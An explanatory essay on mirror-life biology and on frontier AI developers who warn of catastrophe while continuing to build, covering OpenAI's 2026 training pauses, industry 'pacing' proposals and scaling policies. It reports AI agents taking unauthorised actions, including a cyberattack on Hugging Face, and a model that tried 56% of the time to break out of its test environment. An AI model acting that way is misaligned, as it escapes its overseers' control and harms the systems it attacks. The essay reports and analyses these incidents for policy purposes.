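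Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and the immune system clears them. If it failed to respond to mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. Most germs can infect only the species whose defences they have adapted to, but mirror bacteria might infect many kinds of animals and plants. Viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat natural bacteria might not eat them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species with few predators.

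### How some of the builders changed their minds

Chemists made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and others at Purdue University soon pointed out that ordinary life could not attack an escaped mirror organism. Biologists paid little attention because such an organism seemed remote. The geneticist George Church, who later signed the 2024 warning, told *Wired* in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people, according to the forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world*.

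In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalls that everybody there "thought this was cool" and that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease attended. The foundation awarded nearly $4 million that year for early work, and public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

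The doubts came from outside the field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that looks for catastrophic risks, began paying for biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT. In 2022 Esvelt described his worries about mirror life to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists he trusted, but none could reassure him.

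Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group of experts tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first saw no problem, since mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that the body has to detect an invader before it makes antibodies. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared one of the 2019 grants, was also persuaded and became the first author of the warning in *Science*.

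These changes of mind are better evidence than a warning from outsiders would have been, because Adamala and Glass had careers invested in the work. However, the experts were judging an argument rather than experimental results.

### What the scientists argued, and how sure they were

The scientists published a 299-page technical report with the *Science* paper. They do not think anyone can build a mirror bacterium today. They estimated that doing so within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion over about 13 years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives a lower estimate of about half a billion dollars over 10 to 30 years. Even that is more than a hundred times the American grants of 2019. But chemists are making ever larger mirror molecules, while other biologists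 are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. The scientists expect these two lines of well-meant research to lead eventually to mirror life unless there is a deliberate decision to stop.

Adamala and colleagues do not think containment can be trusted to make a mirror bacterium safe. Its makers could design it to need a nutrient that does not exist in nature, much as biologists weakened *E. coli* in the 1970s. But the bacterium might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and other people could copy the method and leave out the safeguard. A few existing antibiotics should work against mirror bacteria because their molecules have no handedness, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean with them. The report, as quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, says that even releasing viruses designed to kill mirror bacteria "would have little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

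Their claims about probability are much weaker. They say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, and call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". According to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*, Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, said there was too little information to estimate the risk definitively.

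"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even contained ones, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also recommended that funders refuse to support work toward creating them. Governments, it added, should consider preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and monitoring sales of the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA.

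This recommendation puts the burden of proof on the builders, who may never be able to meet it. Scientists can test how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules without making a living cell, and reassuring results would weaken the case for a ban. But the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) reports that participants in a British government meeting in January 2025 thought many of the risks would stay unknown unless mirror life were created. The recommended pause is conditional, but it could easily last forever. Esvelt accepts that and thinks the work should stop, perhaps indefinitely.

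### Recommendations since the warning

In 2025 scientists discussed the risks at meetings in Paris, Manchester and Washington. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In February 2026 the World Health Organization published *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, which described catastrophic harm as plausible and the likely benefits as few. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers wrote in March that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that further progress could make it cheaper.

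These bodies did not all reach their views independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of separate investigations would be. WHO's text relies heavily on the *Science* paper. Coefficient Giving helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the warning. That nonprofit asked the US National Academies to hold the Washington workshop, and it provides staff for a policy group described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. The group's chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, so its recommendations could be influential in several countries.

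None of these recommendations is binding. At the Washington workshop the lawyer Alta Charo pointed out that UNESCO's proposed moratorium had no means of enforcement, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) was still urging the United States to start work on laws and treaties, because both take years.

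Ireland (2026) reports in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that no group is known to be actively trying to build a mirror organism. Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have said they aim to make a viable mirror cell. Both can be true, since a laboratory can have that goal while still working on the cell's parts.

### Objections and replies

Some scientists think the warning exaggerates the danger. They point out that certain sugars on the surface of natural germs exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognises both. Participants in the British meeting added that a mirror bacterium's reversed handedness might also stop it from invading cells or doing other things that make natural bacteria harmful. It might also struggle to find food, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it. Ornes reports that Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist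 at the University of Texas, doubts that anyone will make mirror organisms soon and is not sure they would be a threat. Ellington puts them at about "position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity.

These are good reasons to doubt that a catastrophe is certain, but the case against building the organism doesn't need certainty. Bacteria would not have to invade cells to be dangerous, because even modest growth inside the body can do harm, and some nutrients in the body have no handedness. Suppose there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that a mirror bacterium, once made, would eventually kill a tenth of the world's 8 billion people. The expected toll is

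1/1,000 × 1/10 × 8 billion = 800,000 deaths

Mirror bacteria would be worth building only if they saved more lives than that, not counting the lives that other methods of making the same drugs could save.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and critics can fairly reply that the same arithmetic would justify banning any technology for which someone can imagine a disaster. The argument is more persuasive for mirror life because scientists have described how the harm would happen, and because so little is lost by stopping.

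Critics also consider the alarm premature. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, says mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others warn against letting speculation guide policy. But Church has said that a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published work (Noema, *The Doomsday Organism*). Finishing would be much harder, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still puts the organism 10 to 30 years away.

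Waiting for better evidence, which a long delay would normally justify, is risky here because mirror life is an extreme form of the Collingridge dilemma. In their strategy for the United States, Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs before someone builds the organism, and by then it might be too late to control it. Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that people can later correct. This favours not building the organism, because people can reverse a ban but perhaps not a release.

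The most practical objection is that a ban might restrict useful molecules. The body breaks down mirror peptides, which are short chains of mirror amino acids, more slowly than natural ones, so drugs made from them could last longer. Mirror DNA might store data for a long time. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on most of this research, but the limits they propose could affect some of it. For example, participants in the British meeting suggested capping the length of mirror DNA, and acknowledged that this would hamper work on data storage.

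Badly written bans have restricted the wrong research before. Charo told the workshop that bans on human cloning in the 1990s often covered laboratory work that could never have produced a baby. More recently, the American suspension of dangerous pathogen research stopped studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis.

### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate would allow small mirror molecules, and few defend building a mirror bacterium. They disagree mostly about mirror versions of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins.

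| Step | Possible use | Who would stop before it |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror peptides and short mirror DNA | Longer-lasting drugs, tests | Almost nobody |
| Mirror ribosome | Making mirror proteins more cheaply | Adamala and some others |
| Complete mirror genome or protein set | Little apart from building a mirror cell | Adamala and colleagues |
| Mirror bacterium | Mass production of mirror molecules | Adamala and colleagues, UNESCO's committee |

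Adamala would stop before building a mirror ribosome because she thinks it would be fairly straightforward to get from there to a mirror organism. Zhu sees a large gap between a working ribosome and a living cell, and thinks mirror ribosomes could make medically useful proteins more efficiently than chemical synthesis can. Ellington has doubts about the danger, but he told the workshop that the ribosome might be a red line.

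The value of a mirror ribosome depends on how well chemists can make mirror molecules without one. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, thinks chemical synthesis has made mirror cells unnecessary for this purpose, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Participants in the British meeting thought chemists still could not make some promising mirror molecules in large amounts. If they are right, stopping before the ribosome could deprive patients of useful drugs, and the pressure to build one will grow.

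*Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) calls for a more nuanced debate than whether to impose a simple ban, with agreed points at which researchers stop and weigh the benefits and risks of the next step. This would let useful work continue for longer. But the people deciding at each point will have a new tool and a reason to continue, so the plan needs someone with the authority to stop the research.

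### Why stopping was easy, and what would test it

Restraint was easier than in the earlier cases because few laboratories had the skills, no company had a product, and the researchers could move to related work on mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells. According to Szostak, part of the attraction was that a mirror cell would be hard to make. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and gave their owners a strategic advantage. A mirror organism would offer its first builder little benefit and might kill the builder.

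Nautilus' *What to know about mirror life* reports that some teams considered building mirror bacteria but gave up the idea because of the risk. Most of these researchers did not expect to reach that goal for at least a decade, whereas the biologists who paused in 1974 could have started their experiments at once. Cost and difficulty might have stopped the mirror-life teams anyway.

A working mirror ribosome that produced a valuable drug would be a harder test, because firms would then have money to lose. The first ordinary cell built from scratch would also be a harder test, because it would remove one of the main technical obstacles to making a mirror one. Glass imagines a future drug company that promises its mirror organisms are safely contained and asks the public to trust it. Regulators would then have to refuse a product with real customers because of a danger nobody had observed.

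Kalra and colleagues advise the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects a rival of building it as a weapon. The usual argument for matching a rival is weak here because a second mirror organism would not protect anyone from the first. But a government that believed it could control the organism might reject this reasoning.

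## Frontier AI: developers who warn of catastrophe and continue building

Several biologists who had hoped to create mirror life gave up that goal when they came to think it was too dangerous. The heads of the leading AI companies have also warned that their technology could cause a catastrophe, but they have kept building it. Their frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, already have paying customers, unlike mirror organisms. The companies do sometimes stop part of the work. OpenAI paused some of its training twice between July and October 2026 and resumed within weeks each time.

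### Warnings since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked every AI laboratory in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. No leading laboratory agreed to the pause, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

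In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement did not call for any particular action, so they could sign it and continue developing AI as before.

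By 2026 the warnings were more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months, a large group of AI agents as badly behaved as some recent ones but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Unlike most predictions of AI catastrophe, his warning has a date, but it will be hard to check because agents could be capable of this without ever doing it.

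OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. If so, safety checks just before release come too late to prevent some of the harm.

Both companies were responding to a series of incidents in which AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised. The most serious, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, was an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

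### Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers who don't run AI companies have similar worries. In October 2023, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median answer was a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". For another version of the question, which covered only cases where this outcome resulted from people's inability to control AI, the median answer was 10%.

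The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap still suggests that the answers are rough impressions. Nobody calculated them from the probabilities of smaller failures, as nuclear engineers do. Even so, 5% is about 17,000 times the highest chance of igniting the atmosphere that Compton would accept, according to Pearl Buck.

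In 2023, between 38% and 51% of survey respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this bad. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of the 1,580 researchers in a 2024 survey did the same, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey, and worried people may have been more willing to answer. But even if everyone who didn't respond would have put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, 6% to 8% of the people contacted still put it at 10% or more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes much of the doubt about its surveys to misunderstandings of the method.

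Despite their worries, most researchers did not want a slowdown. Asked in the 2023 survey what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower than the current speed, 38% faster and 27% no change. Progress has been much faster since then, so they might answer differently now.

### Reasons for building anyway

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends continuing to build AI and rejects the idea that doing so is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that developers can change the odds through safeguards, testing and careful training, so the question for him was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how* we should do so". He is right that the two questions are connected. In the worked example of the single developer, a cheap safeguard turned a project that society should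 refuse into one it should want. But someone still has to decide whether the danger that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commits Anthropic to very little, because a safe outcome can be possible and still unlikely. He also doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, and the people who would judge that evidence have a great deal to lose by stopping. His condition lets Anthropic continue while doubts about safety are unresolved. Compton's stated condition for building the atomic bomb was a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the atmosphere, so unresolved doubt would have stopped the project.

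The most common reason for continuing is that rivals will build the technology anyway. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued. Amodei also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

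One company's departure would not stop AI, any more than Rotblat's departure stopped the atomic bomb. But a company that stays adds to the pressure on everybody else. In the race model described earlier, more teams usually meant a higher chance of disaster, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Every company can also argue that the others would continue without it. If they would all hold back as long as their rivals did, they need an agreement and a way to check that everyone keeps it.

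The argument is also weaker against short pauses and moderately expensive safeguards. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that safety rules would not make the United States lose its lead over China. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he estimates that the US has about ten times as much computing power as China and that safety regulations would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training.

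Some safeguards appear to need more computing power than that. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If American companies needed 20% more computing power for everything they did and Chinese companies needed no more, a tenfold advantage would shrink to about 8.3-fold (10 ÷ 1.2), which is still a large lead. Long delays would be a greater threat to that lead, because a rival can use the time to catch up however much computing power it has.

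Developers also say that stopping would deprive people of enormous benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose he is broadly right, and that AI would eventually prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A one-year delay would then cost 20 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost about 8 billion, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more than

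20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points

For someone who starts from the survey's median of 5%, the extra year would have to lower the risk to 4.75% to be worthwhile. The benefits of AI are therefore a poor reason to refuse a delay that makes it noticeably safer, though a delay that achieved nothing would be terrible. They are a much better reason not to give up AI permanently. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which AI would offset in 20 years by preventing 20 million deaths a year. Counting the people who would otherwise live in later centuries would make extinction far worse and justify a much longer delay.

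Finally, Amodei argues that a careful company improves the whole industry, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

There is some evidence that competition can strengthen safety commitments. OpenAI first published its policy on dangerous capabilities in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published one, but the British government had also been asking companies for such policies that autumn. Competition can also weaken commitments. Anthropic gave it as a reason for withdrawing its promise to pause.

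Even if other companies copy Anthropic's good practices, the benefit has to outweigh any harm from Anthropic speeding up development. Suppose its example cuts the industry's chance of a disaster from 10% to 8%, but its competition brings the most dangerous systems forward by a year. If safety researchers could have used that year to cut the chance to 7%, Anthropic would have made the world less safe. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the company.

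### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

On 7 August OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's risk policy. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised in its policy to pause development at that level.

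Eleven days later OpenAI revealed a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the start of the reinforcement learning halt to July, so the public learned of some of it only afterwards.

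OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, but told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and engineers moved safety research into the new, more secure systems first. Before going ahead with the largest run, the company wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Under a new rule, staff should pause an activity if the monitoring system reports a likely serious breach and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

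OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level but judged its safeguards good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

OpenAI published some of its test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This is a big improvement, but a user who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses other protections, such as automatic filters, to catch what the model does not refuse.

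In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but if a model made no attempts in 100 tests, for example, its true rate could still be up to 3%. A company that runs a model millions of times needs evidence about much rarer behaviour.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September that OpenAI considered less severe than the one in July. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its latest models and no longer let them use tools. Customers could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the training run involved in the incident and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. It told Condon that it would resume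 "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

KSL reported that OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra | The incident of 20 September |
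| What stopped | Some training for two weeks, a large run for longer, and Astra work below the new security standard | Training, evaluation and tool use for the latest models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests, existing products | Existing products |
| Condition for restarting | Stronger security and monitoring, more evidence of good behaviour | Confidence in additional safeguards |
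| Restart | In stages, with the large run on 28 August | 1 October |

OpenAI made ending these pauses depend more directly on safety than the US government did with its pauses on pathogen research, which were to end when officials finished a policy. But OpenAI set the conditions itself and decided when it had met them. Three weeks after the second restart, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Their findings show that outsiders could find problems the company had missed. But the groups had examined the monitoring that OpenAI used in July, so the findings do not show that the October safeguards were inadequate.

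The pauses delayed Astra but did not prevent its release. OpenAI had said in August that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It later released GPT-6 Astra, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about six weeks after the second pause ended. Pausing for a few weeks evidently did not stop OpenAI from competing, which makes it harder for other companies to claim that they cannot pause without falling too far behind.

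Anthropic was less open about its own pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July.

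### The call to pace the frontier

In his September essay, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first was the Hugging Face incident, which he thought every AI company should treat as its own. The second was that AI systems were starting to do much of the work of building their successors, which he feared could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

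By "pacing" he did not mean halting training or technical progress. He meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
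2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, while recognising how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. By November it had begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wrote that a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The second step needs government help, because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop their products.

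Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that with today's models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the 2023 letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside experts checking compliance. Amodei's first two steps are much the same. Companies could have tried out independent evaluators on the weaker models of 2023, when mistakes would have done less harm, and had a tested system ready by 2026.

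Other companies quickly supported the principle, and by mid-August all the frontier developers had backed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", although Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Altman publicly supported Amodei's call. He had already written in August that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

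Companies can easily agree on pacing while nobody has said what the pace should be. Amodei set no maximum rate of progress in his September essay, so a company could sincerely endorse his definition of pacing and conclude that its current speed already allows enough time for safety. An enforceable agreement would need a limit on something evaluators can measure, such as the share of computing power each company uses to make its models more capable. Gan's model, described earlier, uses a limit of that kind.

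President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that people who wanted it to were trying to stop its progress because it was "leading China by a lot". But a large lead gives the country room to slow down, since competitors are forced to cut precautions when their lead is narrow. Trump also considers fears about AI exaggerated, Condon reports, so he may see nothing to gain from extra time.

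That same week, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety. Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. Sharing information after an accident is useful, but it does not limit how fast either country builds AI. Without Trump's support, companies would have to slow down separately or risk breaking competition law by doing it together.

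### The dispute over motive

Many people doubt that companies would sincerely warn about their own products. Alexander describes three versions of this suspicion. One is that the warnings are hype, since a system powerful enough to kill everyone must also be good enough for office work. Another is that companies want to distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that companies are seeking regulatory capture. If governments think AI is too dangerous for ordinary firms, they may let only a few large, well-connected companies build it.

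Alexander calls all three clearly false. He first points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and put the chance that it would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Bengio turned to activism the same year. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so if the hype theory were true he should be sounding the alarm too, but he isn't worried.

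Some people have risked or given up large sums of money to give such warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

Alexander also points out that some company leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he already worried that companies would race one another and neglect safety, and he hoped to persuade them to cooperate.

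This evidence makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell Anthropic's products. It is less informative about companies that started warning later, or about how a company uses a sincere warning. OpenAI, for instance, told the public that Astra was dangerously good at hacking while looking for customers who wanted AI to defend them against hackers, so the warning was also an advertisement. OpenAI sees such sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). But it also delayed the model and restricted access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, which a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to do.

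The complaint about distraction does not really depend on motives, because even an honest warning can crowd other problems out of the news. Researchers, at least, seem able to worry about both. In the 2023 survey, 86% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easy to spread, and many of the same people feared extinction.

Regulatory capture is the most serious of the three charges, since a company can sincerely fear a disaster and still favour the rules that suit it best. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. If every company slowed by the same amount, the leading companies, including Anthropic, would keep their lead. Evaluators with permanent access would also be a smaller burden for a company with thousands of employees than for a new one. These advantages don't make the proposals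 bad. The leaders of early American aviation wanted federal regulation partly to attract customers, but passengers still needed the rules.

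## Frontier AI: turning acknowledged risk into requirements

AI companies wrote the first safety requirements for frontier AI themselves, in policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. California and the European Union have since required the largest developers to take some of the same precautions. The European Commission can now order a dangerous model off the market, but none of the American laws and agreements described below gives any official that power.

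### Capability thresholds

Under both policies, the company lists dangerous things a future model might be able to do, tests new models for them, and promises particular safeguards once a model can do one of them. Each item on the list is a capability threshold, which is easier to apply than a risk threshold because the company needs to know only what the model can do, not how likely somebody is to cause a disaster with it.

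In OpenAI's framework, a model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

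OpenAI measures a model's help to a novice against what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Without a fixed baseline, danger could build up unnoticed. If five successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by 30% over the model before, no single increase would look large, but together they would multiply the chance by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7.

Anthropic's policy has a similar threshold for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The matching safeguards include security strong enough to stop most criminal groups from stealing the model, and filters that block dangerous conversations.

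In May 2025, Anthropic asked volunteers to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, to test how much its model Claude Opus 4 helped. Those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, but it applied them because it could no longer rule that out. A good written plan is weak evidence that someone could make the weapon, since laboratory skills are hard to learn from text, but a fully realistic test would require making one.

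Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" leave a lot to the company's judgment, but more precise rules also have problems. Amodei writes that if future models had to meet a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter very little could easily take up 95% of a company's compliance effort. Companies can correct a voluntary policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law, but they can also drop a promise that has become inconvenient.

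### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic's original policy committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This commitment did not depend on what competitors did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each capability level with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable.

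Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strict matching of capabilities to safeguards is now mostly a recommendation to the industry. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed the change on competition and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, chiefly if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A company in a close race can nearly always doubt that it is in the lead, so this promise will rarely apply.

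In place of the old promise, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) provides for regular risk reports, a public plan for improving safety, and outside review of some of the reports. Outsiders can learn more about the danger this way, but they cannot make the company act on it.

OpenAI has weakened its promises less. Under its 2023 framework, it could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 version still requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully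 increase the overall risk of severe harm.

People still argue about whether Anthropic broke its word. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Ulysses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless. That goes too far, because OpenAI did pause work on Astra in August 2026 when the model approached the Critical level, as its framework required. Anthropic also paused some training that summer, months after withdrawing its promise, so the text of a policy is a poor guide to whether a company will stop. But a company that wants rivals to pause when it does needs them to believe its promises, and Anthropic has made its own harder to believe.

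### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

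SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, which makes voluntary promises in it enforceable. But the developer can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the withdrawal.

Vague safety frameworks are hard to enforce, so a company that writes its own can gain from keeping it vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

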